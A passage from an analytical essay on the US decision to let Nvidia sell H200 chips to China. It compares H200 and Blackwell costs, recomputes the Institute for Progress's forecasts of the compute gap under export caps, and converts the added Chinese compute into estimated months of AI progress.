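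The same experts estimated that H200s cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwells for the same output when running large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds. DeepSeek's largest models use this design, so a Chinese lab serving the public would probably face a cost disadvantage in that range.

Nvidia has mixed number formats in other claims too. According to the 2024 version of "Huang's law", AI chips improved 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year. That figure compares a 2016 chip's 16-bit speed with a 2024 chip's 4-bit speed, and doubles the 4-bit speed for sparsity. Using dense 16-bit arithmetic throughout, Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 62% a year.

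### What a training cluster of H200s would cost

The chips are easier to compare for training, because most training runs don't need large NVLink groups. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese lab would pay about 50% more for an H200 cluster than an American lab would for a B300 cluster with the same 8-bit speed. The institute published enough of its inputs for readers to check this estimate.

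An eight-chip B300 server does 36,000 TFLOP/s at FP8 and an eight-chip H200 server does 16,000, so a Chinese lab using H200s needs 2.25 times as many servers to match the computing power of a lab using B300s. Each H200 server costs 55% as much to rent as a B300 server and draws about two-thirds as much power. The institute assumes that networking costs rise in proportion to the number of chips.

| Cost | Share of the B300 cluster's cost | H200 cluster's cost as a multiple | Contribution to the total |
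|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Networking | 19% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 10% | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.45 |

Networking accounts for more of the extra cost than the servers do, so a Chinese company that built its network cheaply could get the premium well below 45%. A company that had to buy H200s on the unofficial market would pay far more. In October 2026, sellers there were asking three times the previous year's price. At that price, the H200 cluster would cost 3.2 times as much as its American equivalent, assuming American costs hadn't changed.

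The estimate also assumes that both labs train at 8 bits. A B300 is three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, and the H200 doesn't support FP4 arithmetic. If the American lab could train entirely in FP4, the H200 cluster would cost about 4.4 times as much by the same calculation. The institute estimates that the H200 would deliver 20% of the B300's performance per dollar in that case, which implies a slightly higher ratio of 5.

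Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300 offers 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar as the H200. This falls between the two results because a 4-bit operation counts half as much toward TPP as an 8-bit one. Before the H200 decision, the best chip Nvidia could export to China was the H20, and the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar. A Chinese buyer can therefore get about twice as much TPP per dollar as before.

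American labs were still relying heavily on Hoppers when Trump made the decision. The institute found that Hoppers were the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025, including the top seven. It knew of no published model trained on Blackwells. Developers have typically trained frontier models on each generation for about four years, so the institute expected Hoppers to remain relevant throughout 2026, and the H200, the newest Hopper, possibly well beyond. It expects future generations to stay in frontier use for less time, because Nvidia now releases a new one roughly every year.

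### Whether developers use 4-bit arithmetic

Research from 2024 estimated that training at seven or eight bits of precision gives the best balance between speed and accuracy. Nvidia has since designed a 4-bit format called NVFP4 and used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model, which is small by frontier standards, with little loss of quality.

A model can use FP4 without getting Blackwell's full speed. OpenAI stored much of its open-weight model gpt-oss in 4 bits but did part of the arithmetic at higher precision, so the chips had to use their slower 8-bit circuits. Experts told the Institute for Progress in late 2025 that no AI company was yet getting FP4's extra speed in training.

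FP4 matters less for inference than you would expect from the specifications. An H200 can store a model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which halves the data it has to read for each weight. The amount of data read limits decode, so the H200 gets much the same benefit there as a Blackwell. But in prefill, which depends on arithmetic speed, a Blackwell calculating in 4 bits will pull further ahead.

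Earlier number formats took three to four years to become common in training. If FP4 follows that pattern, it will spread towards the end of the decade. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which Google and Anthropic rely on, couldn't train in 4 bits at the time of the institute's report, so OpenAI, xAI and Meta were better placed to adopt FP4. American labs rarely disclose which formats they use, and there is little public evidence of how much changed in 2026.

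Chinese developers may soon have 4-bit hardware too. The faster roadmap that Huawei presented in September 2026 includes FP4 speeds for the coming Ascend 960PR. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes that roadmap as ambitious. Blackwell would then still have an FP4 advantage over the H200, but American chips would no longer have one over every Chinese chip.

### The institute's forecast for 2026

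The Institute for Progress used these comparisons to forecast how much compute each country would acquire from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, it expected the United States to get 21 times as much as China if developers used only FP8, and 49 times as much if they made full use of FP4. These ratios compare only the compute added by one year's chips. The institute had put the American advantage in installed supercomputing capacity at about five times in October 2025.

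Most of the inputs come from that October study, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). It expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, three-quarters of them for American buyers, and China to produce 167,000. The Chinese figure is the average of two forecasts for Huawei plus 50% for other chipmakers. Both totals are in TPP, which counts the B300's FP4 speed, so chips limited to 8 bits are worth 1.5 times as much in an FP8 comparison. That raises China's output to about 250,000:

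(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 250,000 ≈ 21

For the higher ratio, the institute assumed that 4-bit arithmetic would triple the speed of 70% of American compute. That 70% includes all of Nvidia's output, which is 63% of the American total, and half of Google's, because the TPU's 4-bit format works only for inference. American compute then becomes 2.4 times as large, and the ratio rises to 49. Tripling is a generous assumption, since 4-bit arithmetic only doubles a B200's speed.

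The forecast covers nine scenarios, which vary in how many American chips China gets and in whether sales to China leave fewer chips for everyone else:

- Three scenarios have no legal exports. One also has no smuggling, and in the other two China smuggles in 4% of American output.
- Two "conservative" scenarios start from China buying 26% of Nvidia's planned output, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls.
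- Two "baseline" scenarios raise this to 45%, because some makers of chipmaking equipment earned more than 40% of their revenue from China while it was stockpiling in 2024.
- Two "aggressive" scenarios have the whole American chip industry selling to China on that scale.

Each group with exports or smuggling has two scenarios: one in which suppliers make extra chips for China, and one in which China's chips come out of a fixed supply. For H200 sales, the institute assumed that China would spend what it would have spent on Blackwells, plus up to $15 billion in subsidies, and get 70% as much compute per dollar.

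The published results for unrestricted H200 sales don't quite agree. The summary gives a reduced American advantage of between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The body gives two ranges, 1.3 to 4.0 and 2.1 to 6.7, and describes both as applying if American companies use FP4. The first range must be for FP8, and the sentence is probably missing a "not". In the milder conservative scenario, the published inputs give an advantage of about 3.9 with FP8 and 6.6 with FP4, which supports this reading. The summary's range therefore runs from the lowest FP8 result to the highest FP4 result, and its 1.2 may be the body's 1.3 rounded differently.

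The drop from 21 to 4.0 also overstates the effect of the exports, because the scenario behind the 21 has no smuggling and the export scenarios all include it. With smuggling and no exports, the same inputs give an American advantage of 9.8 at FP8, so smuggling alone accounts for a large part of the drop.

### What sales at the cap would have done

All the export scenarios assume no US limit on quantity. The institute published them a day before Trump's announcement and five weeks before the January rule introduced the cap. Even the conservative scenarios imply sales of 790,000 B300-equivalents (70% of 26% of Nvidia's planned output), or about 1.8 million H200s at FP8. That is twice CNAS's estimate of the cap, so none of the institute's results describes what the rule allowed.

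The table fills the gap by combining the institute's inputs with CNAS's cap of 890,000 H200s and the 90,000 to 120,000 that Nvidia probably sold. An H200 counts as 0.44 of a B300 at FP8, and all smuggled chips as Blackwells, as in the institute's model.

| Case | American advantage at FP8 | With full use of FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling (Institute for Progress) | 21 | 49 |
| 2026 sales, no smuggling | 17–18 | 41–43 |
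| Full cap, no smuggling | 8.0 | 19 |
| No exports, with smuggling | 9.8 | 12 |
| 2026 sales, with smuggling | 8.9–9.1 | 11 |
| Full cap, with smuggling | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Unrestricted sales, with smuggling (Institute for Progress) | 4.0–1.3 | 6.7–2.1 |

The rows with smuggling are more realistic. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, or about 210,000 B300-equivalents at FP8, which is not far below the 276,000 that the institute assumed for 2026. In those rows, sales at the cap would have cut the American advantage in new compute by a little over 40% at FP8, while the sales that took place cut it by less than 10%.

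These figures assume that the H200s came from stock. If Nvidia had made them all in 2026 in place of Blackwells for American customers, the advantage at the full cap without smuggling would have been about 7 instead of 8. The estimate of Chinese production matters about as much. With CNAS's lower estimate, the advantage would rise from 21 to 30 without exports and from 8.0 to 9.2 at the cap.

Later evidence suggests that the institute's production forecast was reasonable. In September 2026 Somala and Bye expected Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei, and the institute's inputs imply a ratio of 26 at FP8. American output may have exceeded the forecast. The institute assumed that Nvidia's production would grow by 88% in 2026, from a base year in which it expected Nvidia to earn $154.7 billion in revenue from data-centre compute. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $196.6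 billion in just the two quarters to October 2026, although this includes networking equipment and may reflect higher prices.

The effect is smaller when measured against all the compute each country has. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. If China has the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted, importing as many chips as the cap allows would lower the ratio to 6.8 to one. The H200s sold in 2026 would lower it to about 8.7 to one, a change well within the uncertainty of the nine-to-one estimate.

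### American and Chinese data centres in late 2026

Rubin increases how much computing power an American competitor gets for the same money, but it doesn't change what an H200 can do for a Chinese lab. If Rubin offered twice the B300's 8-bit performance at the same total cost, for example, an H200 cluster would cost 2.9 times as much as an equally fast Rubin cluster, compared with 1.45 times as much as an equally fast B300 cluster.

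In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. At the time, Huawei was not expected to match the H200 before late 2027, so in 2027 the H200 would trail Nvidia's leading chips by nearly as much as Huawei's best would. His multiples, like McGuire's similar estimate, probably count 4-bit speed in full.

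The largest data centres show the difference in scale more directly. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the compute at one of China's biggest data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and looked for spinning fans and water vapour to see which buildings were running. They then assumed that the running buildings were filled with the chips Huawei had been selling about four months earlier.

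The estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal in compute to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

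Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. It estimates that the chips running now use 170 megawatts, which works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Based on server specifications from the Institute for Progress, H200s would provide roughly 780 per megawatt and B300s 1,200. H200s would therefore give a Chinese operator about 60% more computing power than the site's current chips for the same electricity, but China has plenty of electricity, so this matters less than the number of chips.

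An H200 is as fast as an H100, so these sites are also useful for judging the scale of the sales. The 90,000 to 120,000 H200s that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 have more compute than Horinger had running in November. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about seven times as much compute as Horinger, or just over half as much as Colossus 2.

The full cap would now provide nearly 80% of Colossus 2's computing power. In March 2026, IAPS estimated that 280,000 H200s would match the site, so the full cap would have equaled more than three such sites. The two estimates may differ in method, but most of the change must come from new chips added at the Tennessee site.

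China's compute is also more scattered than America's. Colossus 2 is 14 times the size of Horinger, while total American compute is about nine times China's by Parrack's estimate, so the largest Chinese sites hold a smaller share of the national total. A large shipment of H200s to one company could have changed that and would have helped most with the largest training runs. Under Beijing's rationing, the main buyers reportedly got about 10,000 each on the mainland, an eighth of what Huawei has at Horinger.

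## From added compute to months of progress

Extra chips narrow the American lead only if Chinese labs use them to reach a given level of capability sooner. The time saved is harder to estimate than the number of chips China gets, and most of the prominent figures on the H20 and H200 measure compute rather than time.

### Claims about time

In a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire wrote that three million H200s would give China "at least a two-to-three-year boost" in the computing power it could legally acquire at home. Those are years of growth in Chinese chip output, not years of progress in AI models. McGuire also expected sales on that scale to let DeepSeek and others close the gap with American models "much more quickly", but he didn't say by how much.

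IAPS concluded that the exports would "seriously boost" Chinese frontier AI, citing the 250% increase in compute and the number of users DeepSeek could serve. The Institute for Progress expressed its result as a ratio of American to Chinese compute. Neither organisation's summary converts the compute into months of progress.

In a scenario by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, even though the United States has five times as much compute. This forecast is based on the overall balance of compute and doesn't isolate the effect of the chip sales. The group attributes the short lag to both countries dividing their chips among many companies. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China then gathers two-thirds of its compute into one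 national project, which leaves the leading American company with only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as that project.

In the same essay, the group predicted a much larger effect from enforcing the chip controls. It expected weak enforcement to leave America with a slight lead in 2027 that would shrink to almost nothing by 2030, and strong enforcement to produce a strong lead lasting until 2035 and beyond. That forecast covers smuggling, chipmaking equipment and everything else the controls affect, so there is no sensible way to attribute a share of the difference to the H200. It also depends on AI dramatically speeding up AI research in 2027 and 2028.

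### How far behind Chinese models are

In the most systematic measure of the capability lag, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch measures capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so that models can share a scale even if they took different tests, as hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains. Epoch then works out the lag in three steps:

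1. It lists the models that had the highest score of any model from their country when they came out, leaving out the earliest one for each country.
2. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.
3. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and Epoch averages the daily figures.

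The 14-month maximum is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. Epoch's comparison includes models released up to December 2025. No Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so by Epoch's method the lag had grown to about eight months.

The figures for 2026 are less direct. Epoch AI found that since January the best models with openly released weights had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the US, since nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American models are closed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* gave the same figure, citing a Mozilla report. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may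 fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months, partly because of export controls.

Officials and witnesses have given vaguer estimates. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks said that before DeepSeek people had thought Chinese models were years behind, when they were "only months behind". Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House select committee on China, said "several months or more".

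Part of the disagreement comes from the way companies release models. Progress appears in jumps, and a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. Comparing it with the next American model above it understates the lag, while using the next one below overstates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines. Release timing also affects Epoch's daily method, in which the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out.

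These measurements also leave out unreleased models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed results for three of them, from August, September and November, and the last was clearly better than Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the lag between public models.

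### A simple conversion

The easiest way to turn compute into time is to ask how long the frontier takes to grow by the same factor. If the compute behind frontier models multiplies by g each year, it multiplies by g^t in t years. Setting g^t equal to m, the factor by which the sales increase Chinese compute, gives:

months = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

By McGuire's figure, frontier training compute has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, so a lab that suddenly had 4.2 times as much compute would gain 12 months of progress, and one that doubled its compute would gain 5.8 months.

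Developers also find better algorithms and data, so they need less compute to get the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Multiplying that by the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute gives 25.2-fold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, effective compute at the frontier doubles every 2.6 months, so doubling a developer's compute gains it only 2.6 months of progress.

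The table applies both rates. The results are illustrations, not forecasts from any of the organisations above.

| Chips added | Compared with | Increase | Gain with g = 4.2 | Gain with g = 25.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cap | One year of Chinese production | 250% | 10.5 months | 4.7 months |
| Full cap (890,000 H200s) | Chinese stock of 2.8 million | 32% | 2.3 months | 1.0 month |
| McGuire's 3 million H200s | Same stock | 107% | 6.1 months | 2.7 months |
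| 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Same stock | 21% | 1.6 months | 0.7 months |
| About 89,000 H200s sold | Same stock | 3% | 8 days | 4 days |
| 1.3 million H20s ordered by April 2025 | Same stock | 7% | 17 days | 8 days |

The top row shows the gain from applying the 250% headline figure directly to the American lead. That gain is more than four times as large as the one in the row below, which is for the same chips. Chinese labs keep their old chips, so it is better to compare the new chips with the total stock.

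McGuire's three million H200s would give China as much compute as its own factories would produce in two to three years, but by this method they would advance Chinese models by six months at most. Both figures can be right, because Chinese factories need years to add the compute that frontier developers add in months.

The estimate in the H20 row is probably too low because it counts only arithmetic speed. China's stock of compute was also smaller when the companies placed those orders, so the percentage increase would have been larger. But the roughly 5,300 H20s that Nvidia sold under the August 2025 licences would add less than two hours of progress.

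The formula assumes that the chips start running as soon as they arrive, that the leading Chinese lab's training compute rises by the same percentage as the national stock, and that Chinese developers get as much out of each chip as American developers do. It also assumes that extra chips don't affect how quickly a lab improves its algorithms.

### Which growth rate fits better

The existing lag provides a check on the formula. Parrack put the American advantage in total compute at nine to one. Entering 9 for m gives an expected Chinese lag of 18 months with a growth rate of 4.2 and about eight months with a rate of 25.2. Epoch's average for the actual lag is seven months, and the estimates for 2026 run from four to nine, so the higher growth rate fits better.

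It also roughly reproduces the AI Futures Project's scenario. A fivefold compute advantage gives a lag of 13.5 months at the lower rate and six at the higher, while the group expected three to six months. The agreement may be partly luck, because factors that make China do worse than its compute would predict could be offset by others that help it, such as copying American methods. Still, a predicted lag of a year and a half is hard to reconcile with any of the measurements.

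Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab would need less than two months of progress to make up for going without the 32% more compute that H200 sales at the full cap would add. It would need about six days to make up for the chips that Nvidia sold. But a lab with fewer chips can't count on keeping up that pace, because it needs compute to find the improvements.

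Multiplying 4.2 by 6 also treats the two kinds of progress as fully independent, which they aren't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithmic improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much compute four times as efficient. With such improvements, a lab that gets more chips would also get more out of the algorithms it already has.

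The table's two columns correspond to two extremes. If none of the yearly algorithmic gain depended on scale, the full cap would add 1.0 month of progress. If all of it did, the extra compute would also bring the matching algorithmic gains, and the cap would add 2.3 months. The true value should be somewhere in between. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, a period over which compute changes little. If so, their measurements would include little of the gain that depends on scale.

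Small-scale experiments suggest a slower rate of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, rather than sixfold a year, the full cap would be worth 1.6 months of progress.

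Their result doesn't refute the sixfold estimate. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what GPT-4 needed, so they would miss most gains that appear only at scale. They also left out reinforcement learning and anything labs keep secret. Their work does suggest that Chinese labs could narrow the gap considerably with better data. Making some of that data also takes chips, because developers use existing models to write and filter training text.

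### Kaplan's figures on training compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the most direct recent evidence on how much compute a frontier model needs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, his colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the models had used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

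These numbers are far below the trend of 4.2-fold growth a year. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Three years of growth at that rate would bring a frontier model to about 1.6 × 10^27, roughly 16 times Kaplan's figure of 10^26. Reaching 10^26 in three years requires growth of only 1.7 times a year.

Using 1.7 alone in the formula would make the full cap worth over six months, but that would attribute all of the frontier's progress to compute, the opposite of what Kaplan found. Combining 1.7 with a sixfold algorithmic gain makes the cap worth 1.4 months and the H200s sold worth five days. If algorithms have been improving faster than sixfold, as Kaplan's account suggests, both values are lower still. The estimate for effective compute therefore changes little even if physical compute has grown much more slowly than McGuire thought.

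Anthropic is only one of the companies at the frontier. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, though it labels that estimate speculative. But training compute and capability are only loosely related across companies in the same data. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of the figure for Grok 4, and scored only about two points lower on the ECI. It scored 19 points higher than the original GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute.

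Kaplan's figure also implies that several Chinese companies could do a frontier-sized training run. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H200s could do 10^26 operations in just under five months, and ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received about 10,000 of them on the mainland. Liang said DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s, which could do the same run in 13 days, so he either had much larger runs in mind or overestimated what his American competitors were using.

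This weakens the argument that China needs hundreds of thousands of H200s to train a competitive model at all. But the chips would remain useful, because the final training run is only part of a lab's work. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Chips for experiments

Critics of the sales expect the benefits to compound, partly because a lab with more chips can test more ideas and so improve its algorithms faster.

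One way to estimate the effect comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same researchers and 32% more research compute, a lab's algorithms would improve 13% faster (1.32^0.45 = 1.13). Over a year, the lab would gain 1.6 months of algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for a little over half of the growth in effective compute at the rates used above, so this gain is equivalent to about 0.9 months of overall progress.

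The full cap would thus gain China about as much through a year of experiments as it would directly. The experiments would keep helping in later years, but less each year as the H200s became a smaller part of China's stock. The H200s sold in 2026 would speed up algorithmic progress by 1.4%, which adds about three days of overall progress a year.

The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli notes that the argument about Anthropic doesn't depend on this equation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. In that argument, Tadepalli reduces the share to less than half after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have given its researchers. If that is right, chips contributed much more to the speed of research than METR's estimate implied.

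AI Futures Project reached a similar view of compute by a different method. It estimated that a lab with 1,000 times as much research talent but no more chips would move only 25 times as fast, and concluded that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely matter. By Greenblatt's formula, however, two to four times as much labour would make software progress 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, a considerably larger gain than the full cap would bring. The conclusion about talent is therefore less secure than the one about chips.

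### One lab or the whole country

National figures can hide large effects on a single company. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had about 20,000 Hopper-equivalents. Another 10,000 H200s would raise its compute by half. Under the formula, that would advance DeepSeek by 3.4 months if growth is 4.2 times a year, or 1.5 months if it is 25.2 times a year. The same delivery would advance a company by two to four days if it already had the equivalent of 570,000 H200s, the size of the cluster Oracle was building for ByteDance.

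The capability lag depends on the best Chinese model, so H200s would shorten it most if they went to labs with strong researchers and few chips. If they go mainly to companies that already have plenty of chips or are behind in research, the best Chinese model may not improve.

Concentrating China's existing chips in one project would advance its best AI more than sales up to the full cap. In AI Futures Project's figures, DeepSeek has 1% of the world's compute and the hypothetical national project has 10%. That tenfold increase equals 19 months of progress at the lower growth rate and almost nine at the higher one. This exaggerates the gain for China as a whole, since other Chinese companies start with much more compute than DeepSeek, and merging competing labs would cause problems. But it shows why a country's lead in total compute doesn't directly determine how far ahead its best model is.

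RAND wrote in 2025 that export controls have more effect on "an entire ecosystem" than on individual training runs. Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. A lab that can't afford H200s gains nothing directly from permission to buy them. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

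### Training or serving customers

AI companies use many of their chips for inference, such as answering customers' questions, which doesn't directly improve the next model. If a company splits its new chips between training and inference in the same proportion as its old ones, training compute rises by the same percentage as total compute, so the formula gives the same result. The result changes if the new chips go mainly to one use.

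Beijing's terms steered the H200s towards training. Chinese labs have probably relied on their H800s and smuggled chips for that work, which total about 568,000 H100-equivalents. The 89,000 H200s sold would add 16% to that smaller pool, or 37 days of progress at the lower growth rate and 16 days at the higher. The full cap would add 7.9 months at the lower rate and 3.5 months at the higher.

These are upper estimates, because Chinese labs also train on Ascend chips and on rented chips abroad, and some of the H200s were probably still in Hong Kong. But they show that the months of progress gained depend as much on what the chips replace as on how many there are. Beijing's rationing kept the number of H200s low and probably raised the value of each one for training.

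Outsiders can rarely see how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's allocation. For China there are only outside estimates, such as Corvino's.

Inference can still improve models indirectly, through revenue, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This is another reason the gains of 17 and eight days calculated for the H20 are probably too low.

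### Delays and copying

A lab has to install new chips, connect them and get its software running before it can use them to develop a model. If installation took six months and development another year, the H200s sold in the autumn of 2026 would first contribute to a released model in the spring of 2028. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of the H200 sales from the lag measured in 2026. That lag may reflect the million or more H20s that China bought before the 2025 ban.

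Waiting also reduces the percentage increase, because China keeps adding other chips. If its stock had doubled by the time the H200s were running, H200s up to the full cap would add 16% instead of 32%, and the gain would fall to 1.2 months at the lower rate and about half a month at the higher rate.

Copying also weakens the connection between compute and the lag. AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets leak constantly. Developers learn from competitors' papers and model descriptions, from talking to competitors' models, and from hiring each other's researchers. They can also use distillation, training their own model on a stronger model's answers, to get some of the benefit of the compute and research that went into the stronger model.

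A Chinese lab that can distil a new American model soon after its release may stay within a few months of the frontier with far fewer chips. Extra H200s would then shorten the lag by less than the formula suggests, since the lab's progress would depend largely on when American models are released. The extra chips would matter more if the lab wanted to overtake the American models, because it would then have no better model to distil.

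Ahmed says a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag, as could export controls. If the crackdown works, Chinese labs will have to do more of the research themselves, which will make each chip more valuable to them. The same number of H200s could therefore add more months of progress in 2027 than it would have in 2025, even though the chip would be older.

### A frontier that keeps moving

The formula gives a one-time shift, after which both countries keep improving. If China was going to reach some level of capability seven months after the United States and the full cap brought this forward by a month, China would be six months behind and would need further shipments to get closer. Maintaining the 32% increase would take more H200s every year, because the rest of the stock would be growing.

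The lag also depends on American progress, which the sales could slow slightly. Making the extra H200s may have deprived American customers of up to 190,000 B200s if memory was the scarcest input. That is about 1.7% of American compute if the United States has nine times China's stock. By the same formula, this loss would have set American developers back four days at the lower growth rate and two at the higher, half the time China gained from the H200s it bought.

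Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the average gap of eight points between open and closed models in 2026 would take nearly seven months to close, but Epoch measured an average lag of four months. If both averages are accurate, the frontier moved faster than 14 points a year in 2026. Measuring the lag in months is then misleading, because China could be fewer months behind than before and still have a larger gap in capability.

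Effects of this size would be hard to detect. At 14 points a year, one month of progress is 1.2 points, barely more than the one-point difference that Epoch ignores, and four days is about 0.15. Epoch's interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 alone runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which is more than five months of progress. Even H200 sales up to the full cap might not visibly change the measured lag.

A forecast by Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, may give a better test of whether a lack of chips is holding China back. Its forecasters gave a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI, the level they associated with Anthropic's Fable. In a reply to a reader, the group said China would reach that level if existing trends continued, but that a physical shortage of chips could stop it. If no Chinese model reaches 160 in time, that wouldn't prove a chip shortage was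 the cause, since a crackdown on distillation could have the same result.
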